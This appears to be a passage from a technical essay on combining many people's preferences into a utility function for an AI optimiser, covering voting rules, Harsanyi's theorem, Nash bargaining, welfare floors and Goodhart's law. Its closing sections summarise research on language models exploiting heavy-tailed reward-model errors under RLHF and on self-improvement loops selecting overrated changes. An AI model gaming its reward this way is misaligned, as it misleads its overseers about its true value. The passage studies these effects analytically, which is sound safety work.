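The voting rule must require a challenger to win more than two thirds of the votes in two dimensions, more than three quarters in three dimensions, and almost all of them when there are many dimensions.

*Ideology and existence of 50%-majority equilibria in multidimensional spatial voting models* (Crès and Ünver, 2005) describes the worst case. In two dimensions, it consists of three voters whose favourite points are the corners of a triangle and who prefer whatever is closer to their own corner. From any point inside the triangle, any two of the three voters would prefer to move to the nearest point on the side between their corners, because it is closer to both corners.

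For a finite set of *m* worlds, without assuming convexity, Greenberg's condition becomes *v > n(m − 1)/m*. To see why this is enough, suppose every world loses to some other world by at least *v* votes. If we keep moving from each world to one that beats it, we eventually return to a world we have already visited, completing a cycle of some length *L*. Nobody with a transitive ordering can favour every step of a cycle, so each person votes for at most *L* − 1 of the steps. The *L* steps therefore have at most *n(L − 1)* votes between them, so at least one step has no more than *n(L − 1)/L*. Since *L* is at most *m*, this contradicts the condition.

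Crès and Ünver doubt that Greenberg's worst case is typical of politics, where constitutions and company charters rarely require more than about 70 per cent. They suppose that candidates compete along only a few ideological dimensions, which link many separate issues. If these links are random, then as the number of issues tends to infinity, even the worst case almost surely becomes one where no competing platform beats the mean voter's position under simple majority rule. This helps explain why elections can be stable, but it depends on voters choosing only among platforms within a thin slice of the space, whereas a function that ranks all possible worlds has to cover the whole space.

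Another explanation, from Crès and Tvede, is that people often can't compare two options. In their model, everything a voter strictly prefers to the status quo lies inside a cone whose tip is at the status quo. With ordinary convex preferences, the cone can reach 90 degrees from its axis, but it is narrower for voters who find fewer comparisons clear. If every cone reaches less than 45 degrees from its axis, some option is unbeaten under majority rule, however many dimensions there are. This is because any two majorities share at least one voter, so any two options that majorities prefer to the status quo lie within that voter's cone.

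This kind of stability is poor evidence that people like the result. A person who can't compare two worlds doesn't strictly prefer either, so they won't vote to replace the status quo. The rank criterion has the same weakness, since *tᵢ(x)* treats such a person much like someone who is indifferent.

### The 64 per cent rule

Caplin and Nalebuff (1988), in *On 64%-Majority Rule*, showed that if people are sufficiently similar, an unbeaten option exists even when a challenger needs much less than near-unanimity to win. They restrict both individual preferences and how these are distributed across the population. In *Aggregation and Social Choice* (1991), they generalised the result and proved that, under suitable conditions, the mean voter's favourite option is unbeaten when a challenger needs 64 per cent of the votes.

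The first condition is that preferences are "intermediate". Each person corresponds to a point in a space of characteristics, and for any two options, a flat boundary separates those who prefer one from those who prefer the other. In the usual example, each person prefers whichever option is closer to their own favourite point, so the boundary lies halfway between the two options.

The second condition is that people's characteristics have a σ-concave distribution over a compact, convex region. The density itself is concave when σ = 1, and its logarithm is concave when σ = 0. Under any such distribution, the density between two points never falls below the lower of its values at those points. This rules out two separate camps with few people between them.

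The uniform distribution shows where the figure comes from. Suppose that people's favourite points are spread evenly over a convex region with *k* dimensions, and compare its centre of mass with some challenger. The boundary between their supporters lies on the challenger's side of the centre. The challenger therefore gets no more votes than there are people on one side of a parallel cut through the centre. An inequality due to Grünbaum, which *A generalization of Grünbaum's inequality* (2024) extends to cuts that miss the centre, limits how uneven a cut through the centre can be. The larger side has at most

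*1 − (k/(k + 1))ᵏ*

of the region. This is 50 per cent in one dimension, about 56 per cent in two and about 58 per cent in three. It never exceeds 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63.2 per cent, however many dimensions there are.

### Unbeaten worlds and highly ranked worlds

The 64 per cent rule guarantees little about how highly people rank a world. If at most 64 per cent of people prefer any given world to *x*, then, averaging over the reference set, the average person prefers at most 64 per cent of it to *x*. This bound is weak, because the average person prefers only about half of the set to a world picked at random. The mean voter's favourite may well do much better than the bound, but being unbeaten under a 64 per cent rule doesn't guarantee that.

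A world can win a majority vote against every other world and still rank very low for most people. Suppose that 100 people rank eleven worlds. World *x* is first for 49 of them and tenth for the other 51. Each of the other ten worlds is last for at least five of those 51. Then *x* beats every other world by at least 54 votes to 46, although most people rank it second-worst.

Conversely, a world can lose a majority vote and still rank very high. If we add 999,997 worlds that everyone likes less than a, b and c to Nehring and Pivato's cycle, each of the three still loses a majority vote to one of the others, but everyone ranks all three above the rest of the million. In Greenberg's triangle, two of the three voters want to move away from the centre, but if the reference set is spread evenly over the triangle, each voter ranks the centre in about the top 40 per cent.

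The choice of reference set can reverse such verdicts. If all the weight is split equally among a, b and c, 35 per cent of people rank a last, 25 per cent rank b last and 40 per cent rank c last. None of the three now meets a quota of 90 per cent at any depth below two thirds.

A recent proof uses weights with a similar effect. *An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority* (2026) explains a theorem by Song, Nguyen and Lin that every election has a set of five candidates such that no majority prefers any one other candidate to all five. The proof first constructs weights on the candidates under which every candidate tends to rank low. The theorem concerns sets of five, whereas each optimum of a utility function has to meet the rank criterion by itself.

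More dimensions can make a high rank easier to achieve, even though they make Greenberg's condition stricter. Suppose that people's favourite worlds and the reference set are both spread evenly over a ball, and that people prefer worlds closer to their favourite. In two dimensions, even people whose favourites are at the edge rank the centre in about their top 39 per cent. In 50 dimensions, everyone ranks it in their top 0.1 per cent. Nearly all of a 50-dimensional ball lies close to its surface, so most of the reference set is extreme worlds that are further from any given person's favourite than the centre is. If the reference set contained only worlds very close to the centre, most people would prefer nearly half of them to the centre.

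## How should many people's preferences be combined into one aggregate?

The correlation criterion compares the candidate function *U* with an aggregate *W*, so it is undefined until we choose *W*. Even if we knew exactly what everyone wanted and had decided whose preferences to include, different ways of combining those preferences could favour different worlds.

Suppose ten people value three worlds as follows. Nine of them have the same utilities, and for now everyone's utilities are on one common scale.

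| World | Each of the nine | The tenth person | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 100 | 109 | 100 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 40 | about 1.05 million | 4 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 54 | 0 | 0 |

The sum is largest at A, which nine of the ten people rank last. The product and the minimum are largest at B, which everyone ranks second. Nine people rank C first, but it has the lowest product and minimum.

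If the three worlds have equal weight, the correlation between the sum and the product is about −0.66. Taking the tenth root of the product keeps the worlds in the same order but changes the correlation to −0.31. So choosing *W* means choosing a scale as well as an ordering.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow studied rules that use only people's rankings. Such a rule takes any list of complete and transitive rankings, one per person, and returns a complete and transitive ranking for the group. Arrow added three conditions. If everyone strictly prefers *x* to *y*, the group must too. The group's ranking of *x* and *y* must depend only on how individuals rank those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. No one can be a dictator, a person whose strict preferences the group always shares. Arrow proved that no such rule meets all three conditions when there are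 finitely many people and at least three options.

Majority voting fails because it can produce cycles. The Borda count always gives a transitive ranking, but it violates independence. Suppose three people rank three options x, y, z from best to worst and two people rank them y, z, x. With two points for a first place and one for a second, y beats x by 7 points to 6. If the two people change their ranking to y, x, z, then x beats y by 8 points to 7, although nobody has changed their mind about which of x and y is better.

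A Borda count can still serve as *W*. If nobody is indifferent between any two worlds, adding up everyone's *tᵢ(x)* and reversing the sign gives a Borda score, because *tᵢ(x)* is the share of the reference set that person *i* prefers to *x*. This aggregate doesn't require cardinal utilities, but its ranking of two worlds can depend on which other worlds are in the reference set.

Cardinal utilities alone don't avoid Arrow's result, as Amartya Sen showed in 1970. If each person's zero and unit are arbitrary, someone who values two worlds at 4 and 6 is indistinguishable from someone who values them at 0 and 1,000. So a rule that ranks two worlds using only people's utilities for those two can use only the order in which each person puts them. To use more than that, it has to compare different people's scales or take other worlds into account.

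### Harsanyi's weighted sum

John Harsanyi got a more positive result in 1955 by considering lotteries. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe his aggregation theorem as the usual technical argument for giving an AI system the combined preferences of humanity. It assumes that every person's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, that the group's preferences do so as well, and that the group prefers one lottery to another whenever everybody does. People must also agree about the probabilities. The group's utility function is then a weighted sum of individual ones:

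*W(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x)*,

where the weights are the same for every world.

The proof is short if we also assume that the group is indifferent whenever every individual is. The value of a lottery to the group can then depend only on individuals' expected utilities. If a coin toss decides between two lotteries, each individual's expected utility is the average of its values for the two, and so is the group's. For other odds, the averages are weighted by the probabilities. The group's utility must therefore be a weighted sum of individuals' utilities, plus a constant that doesn't affect how the group ranks lotteries.

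The product and the minimum must therefore break one of Harsanyi's assumptions. Consider a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of A and a 90 per cent chance of C. It gives each of the nine an expected utility of 5.5 and the tenth person 10, so all ten prefer it to B, which gives everyone 4. But the expected product is only 10 for the lottery, compared with about 1.05 million for B. A machine that maximised either the expected product or the expected minimum would choose B, even though all ten people prefer the lottery.

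The machine could instead work out each person's expected utility first and then multiply the results. It would then prefer the lottery to B, but it would no longer satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Suppose two people both want something that only one can have, worth 1 to whoever gets it and 0 to the other. Giving it to either person has a product of 0, while tossing a coin has a product of 0.25, so the machine would prefer the coin toss. The axioms require a coin toss between two equally good options to be exactly as good as either.

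Many people would toss the coin, and Peter Diamond used such a case against Harsanyi in 1967. But a machine that values the toss for its own sake isn't maximising the expected value of any function of the resulting worlds. This is awkward for Ruthenis, who wants to give a single-minded optimiser a utility function equivalent to the product. Either the function scores worlds and the optimiser sometimes picks a lottery that everyone likes less than another, or the optimiser doesn't maximise expected utility.

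Sen, and later John Weymark, objected that Harsanyi's theorem doesn't establish utilitarianism. Utilitarians add up well-being, while the theorem adds up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which are numbers that represent a person's choices between lotteries. Suppose someone is indifferent between a life with 25 units of well-being and a coin toss between lives with 0 and 100 units. Their utility could be the square root of their well-being, which is 5 for the certain life and averages 5 for the coin toss. In Harsanyi's sum, the life with 100 units then counts twice as much as the life with 25, but in a sum of well-being it counts four times as much.

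This is less damaging to an aggregate of preferences than to utilitarian ethics, because Ruthenis's target concerns what people prefer. But in a sum of these utilities, people's attitudes to risk still affect how much their wishes count, even when the worlds being compared involve no risk.

The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. Multiplying someone's utilities by ten and dividing their weight by ten leaves *W* unchanged, so "equal weights" has no meaning until people's utilities have a common unit. In the ten-person example, if each of the nine has a weight of one, the weighted sum is largest at C when the tenth person's weight is below 0.45, and at A when it is above. B never has the largest sum, because everyone prefers the lottery between A and C to B.

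In a separate argument for equal weights, Harsanyi said that someone choosing a world should maximise average utility if they think they are equally likely to be anyone in it. This doesn't solve the problem of comparing utilities between people, because calculating the average already requires a common unit.

### Putting people on one scale

People's choices between lotteries don't determine how much weight to give one person's preferences relative to another's, even when the comparison seems obvious. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of one person who would avoid a minor inconvenience by not wearing a mask, and another who would become severely ill as a result. Most of us would give the second person's preference more weight, but we can't derive that judgment from the two people's choices between lotteries.

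One way to fix the units is range normalisation, which sets each person's worst world in the reference set to 0 and their best to 1. In the ten-person example, the nine then value A, B and C at 0, 0.6 and 1, and the tenth person values them at 1, 0.04 and 0. The sums are 1, 5.44 and 9, so C now has the largest sum instead of A.

Variance normalisation subtracts each person's average utility over the reference set and divides the result by the standard deviation, which measures how widely their utilities spread around that average. With equal weights on the three worlds, the normalised utilities sum to about −10.3, 0.8 and 9.5, so C comes first again.

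These methods can disagree when some people's concerns are narrower than others'. Suppose there are 100 equally weighted worlds. One person wants a particular world and is indifferent among the other 99, while another likes half of the worlds and dislikes the other half. Range normalisation sets the utility gap between good and bad worlds to 1 for both people. Variance normalisation makes it about 10 for the first person and 2 for the second. This compensates people whose preferences matter in few comparisons, but it also gives a single unusual demand about five times as much weight.

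Under either method, adding one terrible world can again change the result. Suppose we add a world D, which the nine value at −994 and the tenth person values at 0. Range normalisation now puts the nine's utilities for the other worlds between 0.995 and 1. The sum is 9.955 for A and 9 for C, so A wins again, as it does under variance normalisation. The nine lose nearly all their influence over the choice between A and C because they would hate D.

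Normalisation also treats everyone's stakes as equal without measuring them. If the only options are a world with the mask and a world without it, range normalisation gives the inconvenience and the illness the same weight. This protects the nine from someone who merely reports large numbers, but it would also underweight someone who really had far more at stake.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that any comparison between people needs a moral justification that utility theory cannot supply. They also doubt that individuals have complete utility functions, since a person may find two options incomparable or change their preferences over time. They would rather give AI systems standards that the people affected have negotiated, and they expect people to agree on such standards more easily than on a scale for every possible consequence.

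That may be a better way to govern AI systems, but it doesn't give us a *W*, because agreed standards need not include a rating of how good each world is. The objection also doesn't show that comparisons are impossible. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people can sometimes make them, as in the mask example, and mention two possible replies, partial comparability and partial social preferences. Under partial comparability, a framework from Sen, we specify a range of acceptable weights and rank one world above another only if its weighted sum is larger for all weights in that range.

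For instance, suppose we are confident only that the tenth person's weight should be between 0.3 and 0.6. Then A and C both rank above B but remain unranked against each other. The correlation criterion could require *U* to correlate with every acceptable sum. This is hard because the sums with weights of 0.3 and 0.6 have a correlation of only about 0.11 with each other, so no function could have a correlation above about 0.74 with both.

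The aggregate also depends on which preferences we add up. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish preferences about one's own welfare from all-things-considered preferences, which also take morality and everything else into account. For example, most users might enjoy an AI that generates copyrighted stories, though some of them might think, all things considered, that it shouldn't. If we add up all-things-considered preferences, people whom others care about count more than once. A child's happiness would count once through the child's preferences and again through each parent's. If we add up only preferences about one's own welfare, the aggregate leaves out much of what people want from a world.

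### The case for the product

If everyone's most abstract values turned out the same, as Ruthenis hopes, there would be little left to combine. In case they don't, he prefers the product of people's utilities to the sum, because the sum is sensitive to utility monsters. This is the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for beings who get so much more utility from resources than anyone else that maximising the total would mean sacrificing everyone else to them. The tenth person is a mild example, since in the original numbers their gain of 100 from moving from C to A outweighs a loss of 5 for each of the other nine.

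Ruthenis takes the alternative from Scott Garrabrant's *Geometric Rationality* (2022), a series of posts about methods that tend to maximise a geometric expectation. When all the possibilities are equally likely, the geometric expectation of *n* positive numbers is the *n*th root of their product, so maximising it is equivalent to maximising the product.

The product doesn't need a common unit. If we divide the tenth person's utilities by 100, the products for all three worlds also fall by a factor of 100, so their order stays the same. This means nobody can become a utility monster just by having utilities on a larger scale. Only proportional changes in a person's utility matter, so doubling one person's utility exactly makes up for halving another's.

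The minimum protects the worst-off person even more strongly, but it can also let one person determine the choice. Garrabrant describes someone who hates everything and whose utility stays close to zero whatever happens. If an eleventh person valued A, B and C at 0.001, 0.0005 and 0, the minimum would be largest at A, even though A is the worst world for nine people and the eleventh hardly cares. The product would still be largest at B, at more than 5,000 times its value at A.

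Ruthenis describes the product as maximising "the expected utility of a randomly-chosen human". That description fits the average, which is 10.9 for A, 4 for B and 5.4 for C, so somebody maximising it would choose A. The product maximises the expected logarithm of a random person's utility, since

*ln(u₁ · u₂ · … · uₙ) = ln u₁ + ln u₂ + … + ln uₙ*,

and the right-hand side is *n* times the average logarithm. In *The Geometric Expectation*, one of the posts in the series, Garrabrant accordingly describes the method as geometrically maximising expected utility when you are uncertain who you are.

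The difference matters because logarithms penalise low values heavily. Raising someone from 1 to 2 adds as much as raising someone else from 50 to 100. The product therefore tends to favour equality, but it doesn't spread utility uniformly, as Ruthenis suggests. If two people could have either 4 each or 2 and 9, the products would be 16 and 18, so the unequal option would rank higher.

*Total utilitarianism is fine* objects that people's utilities already contain all the caution they want. Someone whose utility is proportional to how much they get of some good is indifferent between half the good for certain and an even chance of all of it. If they didn't know who they would be, they would have no reason to prefer a society where everyone gets half to one where half the people get everything and the rest get nothing. Maximising the logarithm of their utility would impose a dislike of risk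 that they don't have.

A defender of the product could answer that the logarithm reflects a view about fairness. When we imagine not knowing who we will be, a bad life is only a possibility, but in the resulting world somebody actually lives it. This view is reasonable, but it is a moral premise that people's preferences don't contain, as is the common unit that the sum requires.

### The zero point and Nash bargaining

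The product avoids comparing units but depends on where each person's zero is. In the ten-person example, adding 0.11 to all of the tenth person's utilities, on a scale from 0 to 100, gives C the largest product instead of B, even though that person's preferences haven't changed. The options' order by sum would stay the same.

A utility of zero for the tenth person in C makes the product zero however much the other nine gain, which gives that person a veto over C. If every available world left somebody at zero, the product would rank them all equally. With billions of people, that would be likely if zero were each person's worst world, so range normalisation works poorly with the product. In the original example, range normalisation puts the nine at zero in A and the tenth person at zero in C, so B wins only because it is nobody's worst world.

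Multiplying utilities also causes problems when they are negative. Two people with utilities of −10 have the same product, 100, as two people with utilities of 10. A commenter on *Should we maximize the geometric expectation of utility* argues that the method suits quantities like wealth, which have a natural zero. If utility means how good or bad an outcome is for someone, or how strongly they want it, it seems to have no lower limit.

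In bargaining, the zero has a clear meaning. John Nash's solution, from 1950, chooses the feasible agreement that maximises

*(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂) … (uₙ − dₙ)*,

where *dᵢ* is what person *i* gets if there is no agreement. Only agreements that leave nobody below their *dᵢ* are eligible, so the veto makes sense: people won't sign something that is worse for them than walking away. Nash derived the formula from a few axioms for situations where the parties can agree on lotteries. The solution must not depend on anyone's zero or unit, must treat identical parties alike, must leave no improvement that everyone would welcome, and must not change when options that the parties didn't choose become unavailable.

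Allowing lotteries over the worlds changes the result for the ten people. If everyone gets a utility of 0 without an agreement, the Nash solution is a 12 per cent chance of A and an 88 per cent chance of C. Each of the nine then has an expected utility of 5.4, and the tenth person has 12. B gets no chance, although it had the largest product of utilities of the three worlds.

Garrabrant also proves that, for given zero points, there are always units under which the Nash solution has both the largest sum and the largest minimum. Here, if we divide the nine people's utilities by 5.4 and the tenth person's by 12, everyone gets 1 under the Nash solution. Any other mixture of A and C has the same sum, 10, but leaves somebody below 1. These units come from the solution itself, however, so they aren't evidence of how much anyone cares.

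For humanity as a whole, it isn't clear what "no agreement" would mean. If it means the status quo, people who are already doing well start with an advantage. Suppose two people are dividing 100 units of money and care only about how much they get. If both would get nothing without an agreement, the Nash solution gives them 50 each. If one would keep 40 and the other would still get nothing, the first person gets 70. If "no agreement" instead means extinction, someone who would like everybody dead can never gain from an agreement, and including them would make the product of everyone's gains unusable for comparing worlds in which people survive.

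### Maximising the sum with limits on harm

We could also keep the sum and separately limit how badly anyone fares. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this for an AI system that repeatedly chooses between two options, such as two patients who need a kidney.

Each option has a list of features, and person *n* has a list of weights *θₙ* that says how much each feature matters to them. For each decision, take the difference between the two options' features and multiply it by the system's probability of choosing the first option, minus one half. The average over all decisions is the system's impact, *ψ*. Person *n*'s welfare, relative to a system that chooses at random, is then

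*Uₙ = θₙ · ψ*,

which means multiplying each entry of *θₙ* by the matching entry of *ψ* and adding up the results.

Welfare is a linear function of the system's impact, although it is a complicated function of the system's internal parameters. The achievable impacts form a convex shape with flat faces. Maximising total welfare is therefore a linear optimisation problem, and it remains one if we add a floor *bₙ* for each person, so that *θₙ · ψ ≥ bₙ*. A floor of zero means that nobody does worse than under random choice, and it can always be met because random choice gives everyone exactly zero. Floors can also apply to the average preferences of a group, or limit each person's loss to a fraction of the most they could have gained.

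Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the best impact under these floors also maximises an ordinary weighted sum, with extra weight for people who would otherwise fall below their floor. This partly fills the gap left by Harsanyi's theorem, because the extra weights follow from how much protection each person needs. Somebody still has to choose the original weights and the floors.

They applied the method to people's actual choices in four areas. The largest comparison of welfare covered 2,387 people from the Community Alignment dataset, who had chosen between responses from language models. Maximising the sum without floors left some of these people worse off than random choice would have, as did standard reward learning, which pools everyone's answers. With floors, nobody fell below the chosen level, but average welfare was lower and dropped further as the floors rose. A few people with binding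 floors accounted for this loss.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also examined a different problem with sums, which is that they reward exaggeration. The tenth person in our example can only gain by claiming to value A at 1,000. A random dictatorship removes this incentive by picking a person at random and making the decision that they would make. It ignores how strongly people feel, so its total welfare can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the maximum. The worst case involves a few people with strong preferences and a majority who lean weakly the other way. In the four datasets, the losses were more moderate:

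| Choices about | Average majority margin | Welfare lost by random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Language model responses | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Charitable food distribution | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 0.41 | 41.8% |

The majority margin is the difference between the shares of people on the two sides of a decision, so it is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if they split evenly. The loss was smaller where the margin was larger. But the food data came from only 19 people, and a loss of two fifths in the trolley problems is not negligible.

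The results depend on describing people's preferences as weighted sums of features. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this assumption by adding squared features. This improved both measures of predictive accuracy only for the kidney data. If people's utilities included the squared terms, a system that ignored them would lose at most 4 per cent of the achievable welfare in any of the four datasets.

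The common unit is harder to defend. The researchers estimated each person's *θₙ* with a model in which larger weights mean more predictable choices. Someone who answers consistently can therefore count for more in the total than someone who hesitates, even if they don't care more about the result. A floor of zero avoids this problem because multiplying a person's weights by a positive number doesn't change whether their welfare is above zero. However, the problem still affects the sum that the system maximises above the floor.

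The floors also apply to averages over many decisions, so a system can compromise by favouring different people at different times. A person who loses in one kidney allocation can gain in another. An optimiser that settles on one world cannot make up for a loss later, so any compromise has to exist within that world. In the ten-person example, a floor of 2 for everyone rules out both A and C and leaves B. If the system could choose between A and C repeatedly, it could meet the same floor on average by choosing C 98 per cent of the time and A the rest.

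## Does correlation with the aggregate ensure a good optimum?

A candidate function *U* can match the aggregate *W* perfectly and still fail the rank criterion, because most people may dislike the best world of a badly chosen aggregate. In the earlier example, nine of the ten people ranked the sum's best world last. Even if we trust our choice of *W*, we still need to know whether a *U* that correlates with *W* has an optimum that *W* rates highly.

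Correlation usually means Pearson correlation. With weights *μ* on the worlds in the reference set, it is

*corr(U, W) = Σ μ(x) (U(x) − Ū)(W(x) − W̄) / (σ_U σ_W)*,

where *Ū* and *W̄* are the averages of the two functions and *σ_U* and *σ_W* are their standard deviations. It equals 1 when *U* is a positive affine transformation of *W*, and −1 when *U* is such a transformation of −*W*. Rank correlation, or Spearman's *ρ*, applies the same formula to the worlds' places in the two orderings and so ignores the size of the gaps. For *m* equally weighted worlds without ties, it simplifies to

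*ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d(x)² / (m(m² − 1))*,

where *d(x)* is the difference between a world's places in the two orderings. Both measures average over the whole reference set, but a maximiser goes to the top of *U*.

### A thousand worlds

Suppose there are 1,000 equally weighted worlds, and *U*'s ranking is the same as *W*'s except that *W*'s worst world is at the top. That world moves up 999 places, and each of the others moves down one. The squared rank differences add up to 999² + 999 = 999,000, so the rank correlation is 0.994, yet a machine that maximises *U* picks the worst world according to *W*.

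More worlds make this problem worse. With *m* worlds, the correlation in this example is 1 − 6/(*m* + 1), which is 0.999994 for a million worlds. In an infinite reference set where no single world has any weight, *U* could rank the worst world highest and still have a correlation of exactly 1.

In a finite set, a high enough rank correlation does limit how low *U*'s best world can be in *W*'s order. If that world is *j* places below the top, the squared rank differences add up to at least *j*² + *j*. With 1,000 worlds, a correlation above about 0.9985 therefore ensures that *U*'s best world is in the better half. Ensuring that it is among the best ten requires a correlation above 0.9999993.

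A function can also have a very good optimum even if it correlates badly with the aggregate. If *U* has the same best world as *W* but reverses the order of the other 999, the rank correlation is −0.994, but maximising *U* still selects the best world.

But this only works if the maximiser can reach that world. If it can't, the next world in *U*'s ranking is *W*'s worst. The rank criterion always has this weakness because it constrains only the optima. The correlation criterion constrains the bulk of the reference set, but a maximiser moves away from the bulk. Meeting both criteria doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose *U* ranks *W*'s best world first, *W*'s worst world second and all the others in *W*'s order. The rank correlation is again 0.994, but if the best world is out of reach, the maximiser picks the worst.

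### Selecting for error

The first example fails because of one misplaced world, but maximising *U* also tends to select an overrated world when the errors are smaller and spread over many worlds, as we might hope they are for real candidate functions. Suppose *U* equals *W* plus an error that is zero on average. A world can rank highest on *U* because *W* is high there or because the error is, so the error for the top-ranked world tends to be positive.

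*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis. Even if every estimate is unbiased, we should expect the option with the highest estimate to be worth less than its estimate. For example, if three options are all worth zero and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is 0.85 on average. This gap shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, which Smith and Winkler confirmed in 2007 when they corrected some of their simulation results.

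A choice can disappoint without being a bad one. *Valuing Winners* (2026) separates overestimating the winner from regret, the value lost by not choosing the best option. There is no regret in the example with three options, because they are all worth the same.

If *W* and the errors are independent and normal, selecting on *U* also works fairly well. If the correlation is 0.8 and we draw 1,000 worlds at random, the world with the highest *U* has a *W* that is on average 2.59 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.24 for the world with the highest *W*. With a correlation of *r*, a share *r*² of the winner's apparent advantage comes from higher *W* rather than error, so here the share is 64 per cent. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives a similar formula for language-model systems that test changes to themselves and keep whatever scores best.

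The curse becomes harmful when *U* is less reliable for some worlds than for others. Suppose one familiar world is worth 1 and *U* rates it correctly, while 100 unfamiliar worlds are worth 0 and *U* rates them with independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-rated unfamiliar world will be rated about 2.5, so the maximiser will almost certainly choose an unfamiliar world over the better, familiar one. This case is more relevant than the one with equal errors because a powerful optimiser can reach many worlds that nobody has had a chance to compare.

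Goodhart's law is a broader version of the same worry. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) names four variants that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished. The regressional variant is the optimiser's curse. In the extremal variant, a relationship that holds for ordinary cases fails for extreme ones, as it does for the thousand worlds. In the causal variant, changing the measure doesn't change what it used to indicate. In the adversarial variant, other people exploit the measure for their own ends.

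These mechanisms don't imply that every proxy becomes harmful, or that stronger optimisation always makes things worse (*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, 2026).

### The tail of the error

The results of optimising *U* depend heavily on how common very large errors are. A distribution's tail describes how quickly extreme values become rare. Normal distributions have light tails, while power laws have heavy ones, because under a power law doubling an extreme value makes it rarer only by a constant factor.

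El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analysed this for a measure that equals the goal plus an independent error. They kept only the options with the highest measure and asked what happens to the goal as the selection becomes stricter. With *U* as the measure and *W* as the goal, they found:

| Distribution of *W* | Distribution of the error | Effect of stricter selection on *U* |
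|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | *W* keeps rising, though its correlation with *U* slowly falls to zero |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | *W* rises, then stays level |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law | *W* rises, then falls back to its average |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | *U* becomes an almost perfect guide to *W* |
| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail | The correlation eventually turns negative |

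El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it is harmful. In the third case, a world with an extremely high *U* must have an enormous error, because *W* cannot exceed 1. The score then gives almost no information about *W*.

They also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that if the errors are heavy-tailed and the correlation is *r*, selecting a share of options smaller than about √(*r*⁻² − 1) can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, we should keep at least about 48 per cent of the options, and with 0.99, at least about 14 per cent. To select the top one per cent safely, we need a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.99 is enough to select roughly the top one in 50 billion.

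This rule is rough even for power laws. In one of their examples where both the goal and the error follow power laws, the rule would have us avoid selecting fewer than one option in 256, but harm begins only at around one in four million. Still, the same correlation can be safe for one kind of error and dangerous for another. We can't find out which kind we have by measuring the correlation, because extreme errors may be too rare to show up in a sample.

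These results assume that the error is independent of the goal, which is doubtful for a function of the whole world. If *U* leaves out something people care about, its errors will probably be largest in the worlds that sacrifice that thing. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption. Suppose that *W* and the error are jointly normal with variances *a* and *b* and covariance *c*. Among worlds where *U* exceeds a high threshold *m*, the average value of *W* is then approximately

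*m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)*.

Majka and El-Mhamdi state this for *a* greater than *b*, but the formula also shows when correlation is enough. Its numerator is the covariance of *U* and *W*, and its denominator is the variance of *U*, so in the jointly normal case any positive correlation makes *W* rise without limit as *U* does. They call this benign because the correlation among the top worlds still goes to zero.

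In their second case, *W* has an exponential distribution and the error is heavy-tailed, with larger errors more likely where *W* is low. The average *W* among worlds where *U* exceeds a threshold falls towards zero, its lowest possible value, as the threshold rises. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. If the density of the error falls with the fourth power of its size, doubling the threshold divides the average *W* by eight, and if it falls with the sixth power, by 32. The correlation between *U* and *W* across all worlds can still be as close to 1 as we like, provided the errors are small enough in most worlds.

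El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe an even worse case, in which the goal becomes infinitely bad although the error has an average of zero and the same variance at every level of the goal. They also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how addictive its content is. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the designers' measure had a correlation of 0.8 with users' real satisfaction. Real satisfaction was 986 for the version that scored highest on the designers' measure, compared with 56,539 for the best version. The satisfaction formula has an extremely sharp peak, so the simulation shows that such a result is possible but not that it is typical.

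Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether staying close to familiar behaviour helps. Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model trained on people's judgements scores the answers. A penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, keeps the trained model close to the original. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get an arbitrarily high reward with almost no divergence and no improvement in true value. These policies behave like the original model nearly all the time and very occasionally produce an answer that the reward model enormously overrates. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty raises true value without limit.

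Light-tailed error is not enough to ensure a good optimum if the error depends on true value. In an example by Kwa and colleagues, true value has a standard normal distribution, and the proxy equals true value except between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with a variance of 4. The correlation is about 0.52, yet almost all the worlds with the highest proxy scores have true values between −1 and 1. Kwa and colleagues say that true value tends to 0 as selection gets stricter. A direct calculation gives 1, because worlds with true values just below 1 need slightly less error to reach a high score. Either way, selection misses the much better worlds that the proxy rates correctly.

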